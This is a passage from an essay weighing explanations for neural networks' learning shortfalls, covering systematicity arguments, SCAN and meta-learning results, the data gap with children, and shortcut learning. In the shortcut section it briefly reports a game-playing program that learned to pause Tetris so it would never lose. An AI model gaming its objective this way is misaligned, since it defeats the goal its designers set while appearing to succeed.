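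Anyone who knew the theorem in 1996 could have foreseen that every successful learner would depend on some assumption beyond its examples. But the theorem applies equally to a perceptron, a transformer and a person, so no one could have used it to predict which learners would fail, or on which problems. Many people went further and predicted from it that each domain would need its own specially designed learner, but the spread of transformers has largely refuted that.

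Predicting a particular failure requires knowing the network's design. Goldblum and colleagues note that a standard transformer does a limited amount of computation for each input, so it cannot carry out many short algorithms that would generalize well. On some recursive problems, transformers have learned shortcuts instead. Networks that can compute for longer on harder inputs may escape that limit, but they would still need an inductive bias. Underdetermination therefore cannot be the common cause, since no experimenter can remove it and see whether the shortfalls shrink. A specific assumption is a better candidate, because an engineer can build it into one network, leave it out of another and compare their mistakes.

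## Missing built-in assumptions as the cause

Nativists hold that people start life with much of the structure that makes their learning possible, and some blame the shortfalls of neural networks on the lack of this structure. One piece of it is the variable, a placeholder in a rule that applies to whatever fills it. Anyone who knows the rule "add -ed to the verb" can form the past tense of a newly invented verb. Another is a stock of parts that keep their meaning in new arrangements, as the words do in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". Developmental psychologists also credit infants with early knowledge of objects and agents, such as the expectation that a hidden toy still exists or that a person reaching for something wants it.

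An engineer can build such structure into a network, but the network might also learn it from examples, in which case nobody would need to build it in.

### The argument from systematic thought

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), gave the best-known argument that neural networks lack recombinable parts. They were attacking connectionism, the theory that the mind itself is a network of simple units joined by weighted links. The argument has four premises:

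1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. The best explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts, and that each part means the same in both.
3. Connectionist networks have no parts in this sense. A link between two units means only that activity in one affects activity in the other.
4. A network could therefore have one of these thoughts and be unable to have the other, and nothing in its design would prevent that.

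They concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network, except perhaps in the way that a computer program is a pattern of activity in circuits.

To support the first premise, they compare knowing a language with memorizing a phrase book. A tourist can learn one page and not the next, but no native speaker of English knows how to say "John loves the girl" without also knowing how to say "the girl loves John". Idioms are an exception, since knowing the words "kick" and "bucket" does little to help someone understand "kick the bucket".

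An example makes the third premise clearer. Suppose a network has one unit for "John is the agent", another for "Mary is the patient", and so on. To represent "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally", it activates six units: John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates and Sally-patient. But "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" activates the same six. A separate unit for each complete combination, such as John-agent-of-loving-Mary, would distinguish the two sentences, but the network would need about as many units as the language has sentences. Those units would also have nothing in common, so the network's having one would be no reason to expect it to have another.

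Fodor and Pylyshyn grant that a neural network can be built to implement a symbol system. *Systematicity redux* describes the resulting challenge as a dilemma in which connectionists either fail to explain systematic thought or explain it by implementing the symbolic theory they hoped to replace. An engineer would be happy with the second option, though it may embarrass a psychologist.

As with Landgrebe and Smith's argument, the lack of a guarantee does not mean that the system will fail. Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded a mechanism that enforces systematicity and saw only one, a symbolic design, but training on systematic data is another possibility. They predicted that, without structured representations, gaps in ability "should proliferate arbitrarily", but did not identify which gaps a trained network would have.

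### A network that could not copy a 1

Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, asked what networks can learn, instead of what they can represent. He trained a network to copy ten-digit binary numbers. It had ten input units and ten output units, one per digit, and ten "hidden" units between them. Trained on all 1,024 numbers, it copied them perfectly. Marcus then trained it on only the even numbers, which in binary all end in 0, and tested it on odd ones. Given 1111111111, it output 1111111110. Adults he tested informally on a five-digit version expected the last digit to be copied like the others.

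The reason is in the formula for adjusting weights:

change in weight = step size × error signal × activity of the sending unit

The last binary digit of an even number is 0, so the input unit for that digit has an activity of 0, and training leaves the weights leading out of it at their random starting values. The correct value for the last output unit is also 0 throughout training, so training pushes that unit towards 0 whatever the input. The other nine output units learn to copy, but each output unit has its own incoming weights, and the formula for adjusting them doesn't depend on what the other output units should produce.

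The rules "copy every digit" and "copy nine digits, then write 0" fit all 512 even numbers equally well. Marcus accepts that the network's choice of the second is reasonable, though people choose the first. More examples of the same kind do not change the network's choice. He argues that a network with one unit per word could learn "an X is an X" for 999 words and still fail on the thousandth. Training on odd numbers in a different task did not help either. Marcus trained a network to copy all the numbers, then to reverse the even ones, and it still could not reverse the odd ones.

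Marcus describes the explanation as clear "in hindsight", so the copying failure is not an example of foresight. But the formula also applies to networks nobody had trained yet, and it shows which inputs they would get wrong, which the no-free-lunch theorem cannot do.

It also suggests a remedy, which is to use the same weight at every position, so that output = w × input. Training on the first nine digits would push w to 1, and the network would then copy the tenth correctly even though that digit had never been 1 in training. Image networks already shared weights across positions in much this way, and transformers now do so for text. Whether a shared weight counts as a variable depends partly on how "variable" is defined. Marcus accepted that a network could avoid the problem if its design implemented operations on variables, and he was criticizing networks whose connections all learn separately.

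### Learning to jump

Twenty years later, when networks were translating between languages, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni (2017) tested whether the old worry still applied. *Generalization without Systematicity* introduced SCAN, a miniature language with 13 words and 20,910 possible commands, each of which must be turned into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes two left turns, a jump and three steps.

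They tried 180 variants of recurrent networks, which read a sequence one word at a time and were then the standard choice for translation. The scores below are the percentages of test commands for which the network got the whole action sequence right, averaged over five training runs. One column gives the scores of the variant that did best overall, and the other gives the highest score any variant reached on each test.

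| What training left out | Best variant overall | Best score by any variant |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of the commands | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Commands needing 24 to 48 actions (the longest in training needed 22) | 13.8% | 20.8% |
| Every longer command containing "turn left" | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| Every longer command containing "jump" | 0.08% | 1.2% |

In the first row, even when the network saw only 4% of the commands, it got about 93% of the rest right. Its gaps do not seem to multiply arbitrarily.

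In the last row, the networks had practised "jump" by itself many times, and had also seen "walk twice", "run twice" and "look twice". A person would work out "jump twice" at once. The networks did better on "turn left" because the action of turning left also occurs in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", which gave them plenty of practice at producing it in longer sequences. They had only ever produced the jump action alone. In one network, the internal representation of "run" was close to that of "look", with a similarity of 0.73 on a scale where identical directions score 1. The closest representation to that of "jump" was that of "run", at only 0.15.

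Perhaps the networks simply lacked evidence that jumping is the same sort of thing as walking. To check, Lake and Baroni added a few longer "jump" commands to the training set. With 8 of them, the best network got 38.3% of the remaining ones right; with 16 it got 77.8%, and with 32 it got 88.4%. The improvement was gradual, whereas somebody who grasps the rule for "twice" needs no such examples. They concluded that the missing ingredient was the ability to extract rules such as

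translate(x twice) = translate(x) translate(x)

and suggested that its absence also contributes to the networks' appetite for data.

These results support a conjecture Marcus made in 2001, and recalled in his 2018 critique, that an earlier kind of recurrent network would have trouble extending sentence structure to unfamiliar cases. But SCAN is only one test. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct reply, argued that SCAN does not necessarily measure strong generalization, because networks that did well on it did not always do well on the reverse task of turning actions back into commands.

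*Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) describes a recurrent network built to handle the arrangement of words separately from their meanings. It generalized substantially better on SCAN than other recurrent networks. This comparison supports the nativist case, but it doesn't show that building in structure is the only way to achieve such generalization.

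### Practice instead of wiring

The most important evidence against this explanation came from the same two researchers. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) took an ordinary transformer with about 1.4 million weights, which is small by current standards, and changed only its training. Instead of one language, it practised on 100,000 small tasks, most of them with a different randomly generated grammar. In each task, the network received some worked examples and had to interpret new instructions in the same grammar. A word could mean one thing in one task and something else in the next, so memorizing meanings was useless, and the network had to learn to work them out from the examples. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn.

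They then gave people and the network the same test. The invented word "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "repeat the previous circle three times", so "dax fep" would mean three red circles. After 14 examples, 25 people got 80.7% of new instructions exactly right, and the network, with its weights frozen, got 82.4%. When the answer had to be longer than any in the examples, people got 72.5% right and the network 77.8%.

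These scores are close partly by design, because the researchers had mixed typical human mistakes into the training answers at roughly the rate people made them. A more telling result is that the most systematic of the trained networks got everything right when it always gave its most probable answer instead of sampling among likely ones. People were mostly systematic, but they made enough errors to weaken the idea that the mind applies rules without exception.

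On SCAN, a standard transformer failed on 99.27% of the held-out "jump" commands. Meta-training, in which the network practiced on versions of the task with changing word meanings, cut the error rate to 0.22%. On COGS, which tests the conversion of English sentences into logical form, it cut the error rate for new uses of words from 6.08% to 0.87%. The meta-trained network still failed on every command in SCAN's length test, which uses longer sequences, and on every item in three COGS tests that used new sentence structures.

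So the ability to recombine words does not have to be built in. The same experiment also separates failure to recombine words from failure to handle longer sequences, since a change that nearly eliminated the first did not affect the second. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already distinguished the two abilities, calling the ability to handle ever longer thoughts "productivity".

A nativist can reply that people still supplied the structure. The researchers generated the practice grammars from rules they understood, so they moved the assumption from the network into its training tasks. Lake and Baroni agree that no child learns from thousands of artificial grammars, and that the method does not extend to forms of generalization unlike those the network practised. They add that children's ability to combine words also improves with experience, and that people need years of schooling to reason systematically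 in mathematics and logic.

### Teaching a network to expect language

If practice can give a neural network an assumption, it may also help the network learn from ordinary language more quickly. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2025) starts from a Bayesian model, which assigns a probability to each possible rule before receiving any data and then updates those probabilities. Such a model can learn from very few examples because it starts with some rules rated much more probable than others, but it is usually too rigid to handle real text.

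Their method draws many artificial languages from the Bayesian model's initial preferences and has a network practise learning them. This practice gives the network starting weights from which it can quickly learn another language of that kind. The network learned formal patterns from a few examples, much as the Bayesian model did. After further training on English, it did better than a standard network on recursion (the nesting of phrases inside phrases) and priming (the way one sentence makes another with the same structure more expected).

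This is good evidence that the right starting point makes learning easier, but it is less clear what the network starts out with. In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, Goodale and colleagues (2025) found that training on a single artificial language could help as much as training on 5,000, as long as a useful mechanism, such as a counter, helped the network learn that language. The network may therefore have acquired a reusable tool instead of a general preference for language-like patterns. Both explanations fit the idea that networks lack something helpful at the start, but they differ on what should be added.

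The linguist Noam Chomsky and others have made the bolder claim that language models learn languages impossible for people as easily as real ones. If that were true, the models would have no relevant bias. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the claim by training small GPT-2 models from scratch on English and on systematically altered versions of it. Some versions shuffled the words of each sentence. Others kept the word order but added an unnatural rule, such as placing the marker that shows whether a verb is singular or plural four words after the verb.

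The models learned English more efficiently than the damaged versions, and had the most trouble with random shuffling. Chomsky's claim was therefore wrong for these models, although nobody had built a grammar into them. It doesn't follow that they share the human bias, because shuffling destroys information that any learner would need to predict the next word. The counting rule is a better test, but the linguist Tim Hunter objected that the unnatural language differed from the control in distance as well as in counting, since the control placed the marker immediately after the verb. A fairer comparison would match the counting rule with one that moves the marker just as far but depends on phrases, as the rules of human languages do.

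### Recombination tests since 2023

Small networks trained in the ordinary way still fail these tests. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) reports that the first transformers tested on COGS scored 96–99% on familiar kinds of sentences but 16–35% on new combinations. In *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025), transformers trained directly on SCAN did well on the random split but failed on longer commands and new templates.

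The same work introduced a system called MIRAGE, which scored 99.59% on SCAN after training only on randomly generated grammars. Unlike the networks of 2018, it also handled the length test. But it received a specification of SCAN's grammar at test time, so it had learned to apply rules that somebody else had written rather than to discover them from examples.

Other specialized methods are also nearly perfect on SCAN and COGS. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) finds that some of these methods need extra training data, while others need drastic design changes that have not been shown to work beyond such benchmarks. Researchers have also tried changing the feedback. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) compares imitation of correct answers with reinforcement learning on SCAN, COGS and two sets of database questions.

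In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Denny Zhou and colleagues used 14 worked examples to prompt a large language model, trained on text and code, to break each SCAN command into simpler ones before answering. It got at least 99% right on every split, including the length split. The same model got only 16% right with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. The prompt helped by showing how to divide the problem, and SCAN may have been in the training data, since the benchmark was public. Even so, a network without purpose-built grammatical machinery applied the rules to sequences as long as those on which the networks of 2018 had failed.

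General-purpose models have since gone far beyond such puzzles. They write working programs and formal proofs, which requires combining known functions and definitions in new arrangements. Neural networks can therefore recombine parts, though they may do so less reliably than people or need far more practice.

Missing structure has much less support as an explanation of the other shortfalls. Success on SCAN has no obvious bearing on whether a model invents a date of birth, and a network that handled variables perfectly would still learn nothing after training if its weights stayed fixed.

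### The bitter lesson

The main objection to building in more structure comes from the history of the field. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that can use growing amounts of computation have repeatedly beaten methods based on human knowledge. Chess programs won through massive search, and statistical speech recognizers overtook systems based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Built-in knowledge usually helped at first, then limited further progress. Sutton advised building in only methods of search and learning, and letting those methods discover the contents of the mind.

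History alone cannot show why the general methods won, because computers, data and algorithms all improved together. Controlled experiments are more informative, and *What cognitive science can learn from AI* describes several. In one, led by Felix Hill, agents learned the same instructions and were tested on the same new combinations, but in different surroundings. Those that learned in an interactive three-dimensional world got 100% of the new combinations right, much better than those that learned from still images. In another, researchers trained a transformer on varying numbers of simple prediction problems. When there were few, it treated every new problem as one it had already seen. Once the variety passed a certain point, it began to solve unseen problems almost as well as the ideal method. In both cases, richer experience produced an ability to generalise that a nativist might have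 expected an engineer to build in.

Nativists fairly reply that successful systems contain more built-in structure than the lesson suggests. Marcus points to convolution, the weight-sharing design behind much of the progress in image recognition. It lets a network that can recognize a circle in one corner of a picture recognize it in another without separate training. Sutton acknowledged that convolution was one of the few ideas modern vision systems had kept, so the disagreement is largely about how much structure to build in and how specific it should be.

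Work on video games shows that building in specific structure can help a system handle changes to a task but limit the range of tasks it can learn. DeepMind's game-playing networks learned the Atari game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, well enough to impress many observers. But as Marcus recounts, researchers at the company Vicarious found that a later version failed when they moved the paddle to a different height or put a wall in the middle of the screen. Such changes should hardly affect a system that has a concept of a paddle as an object. Vicarious's alternative, schema networks, could handle a number of these changes but apparently lacked the ability of DeepMind's system to learn many different games.

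The nativists' other reply is that learning everything from experience takes a great deal of data. A researcher responding to *What cognitive science can learn from AI* argued that networks trained on orders of magnitude more data than people receive must be missing innate structure, and doubted that pretraining is a reasonable stand-in for evolution. This argument is compatible with Sutton's history. A company that can buy more computers may do better by training on more data than by working out what infants know, even if infants know a lot. Missing structure would then increase the data and computing needed to learn, but would not make learning impossible.

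## Needing too many examples as the cause

Neural networks learn from far more data than people do, and some writers see this as their main weakness. A learner that needs thousands of examples of everything will do badly at anything that rarely appears in its training data, and much of what people deal with is rare.

Sample efficiency is how few examples or trials a learner needs to reach a given level of performance, while compute efficiency is how little calculation it needs. Going over the same book ten times takes ten times the calculation of going over it once but no extra text, so repetition can reduce the data needed by using more calculation. AI companies have mostly used new text instead, because it was usually cheaper than more passes over old text.

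In-context learning is different again. A large language model can pick up an invented word from one definition, but only after training on trillions of tokens. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, concluded that models trained on at most 100 million words could not learn reliably from examples in their input. They cite earlier evidence that the necessary circuits form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. How efficient a learner looks therefore depends on whether we start counting at birth or after an education. (The puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, for instance, count a player's actions in an unfamiliar game but not what the player learned beforehand.)

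### The size of the gap

In June 2026 Patel, the podcaster who had interviewed Sutskever, published an essay called *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He estimates that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour, which adds up to roughly 200 million by adulthood:

2,000 words × 16 waking hours × 365 days × 18 years ≈ 210 million

Developers train the leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times the amount a person gets, and 200 trillion is a million times. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) gives a smaller ratio, with language models typically needing 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as children, who learn a language from 100 million or fewer.

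Patel doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years. He thinks developers have mainly widened and improved the training distribution. He argues that even reinforcement learning is largely a way of producing data, since a model attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times and then trains on the attempts that worked. Developers also pay experts for examples. Patel found data companies advertising for people to polish Word documents or draft securities filings, and he reckons each skill takes at least hundreds of such experts.

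Patel also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that openly released models trail the best closed ones by only four months. Rivals can train on a model's public outputs but cannot see how its developers trained it, so he infers that data matter more than technique. The inference is loose, because techniques also spread through publications and when researchers change jobs.

### Why a larger model would not be enough

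Larger models learn more from each example, and the brain is larger than any of them. Patel compares its 100 trillion or so connections with the roughly 5 trillion weights of a leading model. A formula that researchers at DeepMind published in 2022, known as the Chinchilla scaling law, shows how much extra size could help:

loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The researchers estimated the other constants by training many models and found a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

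The amount of calculation in training is roughly proportional to N × D, so on a fixed budget a 1% larger model has to make do with 1% less text. The larger size lowers the term A/Nᵃ by a%, and the lost text raises B/Dᵇ by b%. At the best compromise, which makes the model "compute-optimal", these effects cancel:

a × A/Nᵃ = b × B/Dᵇ, so A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ = (1 + b/a) × B/Dᵇ

In an infinitely large model, A/Nᵃ disappears. The data term can then grow by a factor of 1 + b/a without raising the loss, which means that the model needs less text by a factor of

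(1 + b/a)^(1/b) = (1 + 0.28/0.34)^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Patel puts this figure at about 10. That is very small compared with a gap of 50,000 or more, and he concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether".

However, commercial models are not compute-optimal. Developers keep them small so that they are cheap to run, and compensate with more text. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, put the excess at up to 100 times the optimal amount. For such a model, size is a more serious limit, and the same formula gives a much bigger saving:

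| Starting model | Reduction in data if 20 times larger | Reduction in data if infinitely large |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal | 4.5 times | 8.5 times |
| Trained on 100 times the optimal text for its size | 45 times | 140 times |

Even a 140-fold reduction would leave a gap of a factor of several hundred to several thousand. Patel's conclusion still holds, although his figure of 10 understates how much increasing size could help current models.

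The formula also describes only one way of training, and nobody has tested it anywhere near infinite size. It concerns loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, which is a poor basis for comparing models with people because language models already predict the next word better than people do. The calculation shows how much text a bigger model would need to predict as well as a smaller one, but a person who has heard or read 200 million words never predicts that well.

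In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern (2024) speculates that vastly oversized networks might generalize as people do if trained with unusually large steps and strong complexity penalties. Such training might abruptly shift a network from memorizing examples to finding the rule behind them. The constants fitted to ordinary training would then not apply, but the proposal remains untested at the scale that matters.

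### Is the comparison fair?

One objection is that evolution has already done a person's pretraining. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold anything like a full set of trained weights. Its about 3 billion letters, of four kinds, would fit in 0.75 gigabytes, while the largest models occupy terabytes. Patel thinks evolution instead supplied good settings and good loss functions, meaning the drives and rewards that steer learning.

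That rules out a large store of inherited knowledge, but not a powerful inductive bias, which can be very compact. For instance, sharing one weight across all positions takes a few lines of code and would have solved Marcus's copying task.

Patel's 200 million words also leave out everything that people see, hear and touch. He estimates that including the senses would raise the total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. But measured in bits, a child receives more data than a language model does, though much of the child's data is repetitive. A human retina sends the brain perhaps 10 million bits a second, or about 250 terabytes in the waking hours of the first twelve years, while 40 trillion tokens of text take up about 80 terabytes.

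But Patel points out that blind people are no less intelligent without this visual data, so the quantity of sensory data alone seems unlikely to explain human learning. His other example is less convincing. He says that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words, but a deaf child whose parents sign can receive plenty of language by eye.

The learner driver is a harder case because a teenager who needs about 20 hours of practice has already spent 16 years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. Dubey and colleagues (2018) showed how much such knowledge matters by redrawing a simple video game. When they disguised the objects so that players could no longer recognize ladders, keys or monsters, the time people took to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Most of the changes hardly affected a reinforcement-learning program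 tested on a similar game, because it had no prior knowledge of what objects such as ladders are for.

Patel counts all 16 years of the driver's life as training and still estimates that Tesla and Waymo have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times more data. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised system. At 30 miles an hour, that is about 3,600 times the waking hours of a 16-year-old. Waymo's roughly 200 million driverless miles are only about 70 times those waking hours, although Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Neither mileage directly measures training data. Hardware may also explain part of the need for so much data, since the network has to fit into a car's computer and, by the scaling law, small networks need more data.

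Even so, the teenager's earlier experience doesn't fully explain the difference. If it did, an engineer could train a general-purpose network on the equivalent of 16 years of videos, games and books, then teach it to drive in 20 hours. Nobody has managed this, though it would be far easier than what the car companies do.

Comparing a whole training run with one human lesson is also misleading. A single run teaches a model dozens of languages, a great deal of programming and much of what is in medical and legal textbooks. Nobody learns all of that from 200 million words. Once trained, the model can often use an unfamiliar programming library after reading the manual. O'Neill, in *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, accepts the million-fold figure but says it measures "the wrong loop".

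Patel answers that additional skills still take a lot of training after pretraining, whereas an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn one more programming language. This is a better comparison than the million-fold ratio, because both the person and the model start with an education. But it compares how a person gains a lasting skill with how developers change a model's weights, and leaves out what the model can learn from a manual in its input.

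### Models trained on a child's share of words

A fairer test would give a network about as many words as a child hears and examine it only on what children learn. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, does roughly this, limiting training text to 10 million or 100 million words. Its main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences like "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

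Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) reviewed the results in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*. The best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, compared with about 90% for individual adults. Children have adult-like grammar by age five, after hearing roughly 50 million words. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on rarer constructions that interest linguists. Such models did barely better than chance at forming questions, and increasing the training data from 10 million to 50 million words didn't help.

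These figures understate how much the networks read, because most networks went over their text several times. Ten passes over 100 million words make a billion words of reading, whereas a child hears each sentence once.

Still, a gap of a few points in grammar is far smaller than a factor of a million. Charpentier and colleagues found that some entries did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. The small models fell well short on broader tests of language understanding, and their scores on a test of everyday knowledge stayed close to chance. Much of the extra text used to train a commercial model must therefore help it learn things other than grammar, such as facts about the world.

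Attempts to copy a child's circumstances in training have so far achieved little. Neither ordering the text from simple to difficult nor using more speech addressed to children consistently helped. In *Brains over Bots*, published by the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, the institute's Caroline Rowland attributes children's speed to learning actively and with their bodies. Children point at things, crawl towards them and put them in their mouths.

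BabyLM has tested limited versions of this idea. According to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), no entry trained on images as well as text beat the organizers' own models, and no entry that learned from a larger "teacher" model beat the best text-only entries. A model in a separate workshop paper did beat the image baselines, and its authors thought the ready-made image data had held competitors back. Exchanging text with a chatbot is also a poor substitute for physically exploring a room.

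In August 2026 the Stanford cognitive scientist Michael Frank told MIT Technology Review that toddlers begin to produce sentences after 10 to 30 million words, but that GPT-2 trained on 30 million words is "a nonsense generator" (Wilkins, 2026, *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*).

Other research from the same year is more favourable to networks. Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026), in *The Richness of Experience*, recorded families at home for most of a child's first thousand days. For each of eight children, they trained a separate network from random weights on the 6 to 27 million words spoken around that child, proceeding day by day. Each network learned units resembling English speech sounds, then thousands of words, at a pace close to that child's.

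The researchers made the task easier by transcribing the recordings and having a computer read the words clearly, without the noise of a real home. A network counted as having learned a word when it could reliably predict the word's sequence of sounds, which is much less than knowing what the word means. The close match with each child also depended partly on three settings that the researchers adjusted, including how much old speech each network went over again. Still, a general learning method with no built-in vocabulary or grammar found many of the words in the speech that one child heard.

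The networks needed both a lot of speech and the chance to replay it. According to *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* (Кузнецова–Фантони, 2026), networks that received only part of a child's recordings learned far fewer words, as did those that could not replay earlier speech at the end of each day. The replay was meant to imitate what memory does during sleep.

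### Better text or better learners

If needing many examples is a lasting property of learning from data, better network designs should have done little to reduce that need. Patel and Han measured something close to this. They took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the computing needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

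These are reductions in computing, not in examples. Computing is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of text, so if both shrank equally, a 3.7-fold reduction in computing would cut the text needed by only about half. In that case, six years of published work on design would have barely narrowed the gap.

This result may not apply directly to the largest models. Patel and Han say that the main benefit of new designs may have been to make enormous training runs possible, a benefit that small experiments cannot show. They also expect careful selection of text to matter less for big models, which have room for mediocre material. Finally, they compared public recipes, which nobody had designed to use less text.

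Researchers who do aim to use less text have had more success. When text is scarce, training on it four times can be almost as good as having four times as much. Too many passes, or too large a network, eventually lead to memorization, but a much stronger penalty on large weights delays this. With limited text, the best penalty for the largest networks was 30 times the usual one. Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write new documents related to those in an existing collection, then added its output to the training text. This gave up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have given.

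Some game-playing networks already learn as quickly as people. EfficientZero V2, from 2024, builds a model of an Atari game, tries out moves in that model before making them, and repeatedly reprocesses its past experience. After about two hours of play, it beat the human benchmark on 15 of 26 games. It did very badly on others, especially games that require long exploration before any reward. It scored 100 points in one of these, compared with about 70,000 for people.

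Even if their savings could be combined, these methods would not come close to closing a gap of thousands for language. But they show that the number of examples a network needs depends in large part on how it uses them, and not only on the fact that it learns from data. Most of the methods that save examples do so by using more computation.

### Practice that nobody has recorded

Inefficient learning may not matter commercially for common work. Patel notes that a company pays to train a model once and can then spread the cost over billions of sessions. Inefficient learning is a bigger problem for tasks with few examples.

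Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that most tasks lack relevant data, and that even an enormous gain in sample efficiency would not help "if the sum of relevant data is 0". The web has plenty of writing about how to negotiate or raise money for a company, but almost no step-by-step records of people doing it. Reed compares training on such text to teaching a chess program with commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception because the text is the work itself. He suggests imagining how slowly AI would have learned to program if the internet had never existed, and says that most other occupations are in that position now.

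Reed argues that simulated practice does not solve the problem, because a simulator must be able to tell good work from bad. He cites evidence that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test. In other cases, the necessary information does not exist yet. For example, nobody knows how customers will react to a new product until someone offers it to them. Reed concludes that AI systems will have to learn most jobs by doing them in the real economy.

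The argument explains well why AI has advanced so much faster in programming and formal mathematics than in management. But people starting a new job also have no recorded practice to learn from, and they get their practice by working. How long that takes depends on sample efficiency. Someone who needs 20 negotiations to become competent, and does two a week, is ready in ten weeks. A learner that needs 20,000 would take almost two centuries at the same rate, though a thousand copies that pooled their experience could also finish in ten weeks. Missing practice data and inefficient learning therefore make each other worse and are not really rival explanations.

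Reed anticipates something like this reply. He doubts that researchers could perfect a fast learner inside a data centre, because they would need a wide range of real problems to test it on. They do have some, such as unfamiliar games and the BabyLM tests, but a method that does well on those might still fail at negotiation.

### A cause or a measurement?

Sample efficiency is a count of examples, so it can't cause anything by itself. In the experiments where it changed, it was a symptom of something else that had changed. Lake and Baroni's networks needed dozens of extra "jump" commands, but almost none after a different kind of practice. Raviv and colleagues' networks learned fewer words from the same speech when they could not replay it.

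Even if needing too many examples is a symptom, it can cause other shortfalls. A model that needs many examples of a fact to learn it will be unreliable about people whom its training text mentions only once, and may invent their dates of birth. It will also do worse in languages with little written material. More text should reduce these errors even if the learning method stays the same, so needing too many examples does cause some of the shortfalls.

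Needing too many examples cannot explain every shortfall. When two genes both correlate with a trait, more measurements of the same kind would not reveal which one causes it. Training a network on more text before release would not help it remember a user's correction if its weights are fixed afterwards. Even a perfectly efficient learner would have both problems if it received the same kind of data and stopped learning at the same point.

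The number of examples needed may also reflect different things in different tasks. In driving, it may partly reflect the size of the car's computer, and in the Atari games, a poor strategy for exploring. In grammar, results from the BabyLM competition suggest that it may partly reflect a preference for the wrong kind of rule. Researchers trained models on examples that fitted two rules equally well, one about the surface of a sentence, such as whether "the" comes before "a", and one about its structure, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing". According to Bazin and colleagues, most entries in the first competition favoured the surface rule, while the winner of the 100-million-word track leaned slightly towards structure. A learner that starts with the wrong kind of rule needs extra examples to correct it, and examples that fit both rules can't do that.

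## Learning shortcuts as the cause

A learner that prefers the wrong kind of rule can keep using it as long as it fits the examples. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues build on this fact to make the most explicit claim of a common cause in the literature. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), they argue that many failures of deep networks are "different symptoms of the same underlying problem", which is that networks adopt unintended rules that happen to work on the training data.

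Their cases come from very different fields. BERT, a language model from 2018, beat chance at picking the right line of argument partly by detecting words such as "not". A game-playing program learned to pause Tetris so it would never lose. A hiring tool developed by Amazon favoured men, and removing applicants' names did not help because the tool could still infer gender from the names of women's colleges.

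### Shortcuts and overfitting

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. When the shapes appeared in other places, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to tell them apart by location rather than shape.

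| Rule | Training pictures | New pictures, same layout | New pictures, shapes moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any white pixel means "star" | fails | fails | fails |
| Memorize each training picture | works | fails | fails |
| Go by location | works | works | fails |
| Go by shape | works | works | works |

Memorizing is an extreme case of overfitting, and an ordinary test set exposes it. A shortcut such as classifying shapes by location works on an ordinary test set and fails only when the test data differ systematically from the training data in a way that breaks that shortcut. The moons were smaller than the stars, so a rule that counts white pixels would still work if the shapes were moved, and would fail only if their sizes varied.

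A shortcut is a rule that a network's inductive bias can lead it to learn. The network in this experiment had separate weights for each position. A convolutional network, which shares its weights across positions, could not have learned the location shortcut, though it might have learned another.

### How training settles on the background

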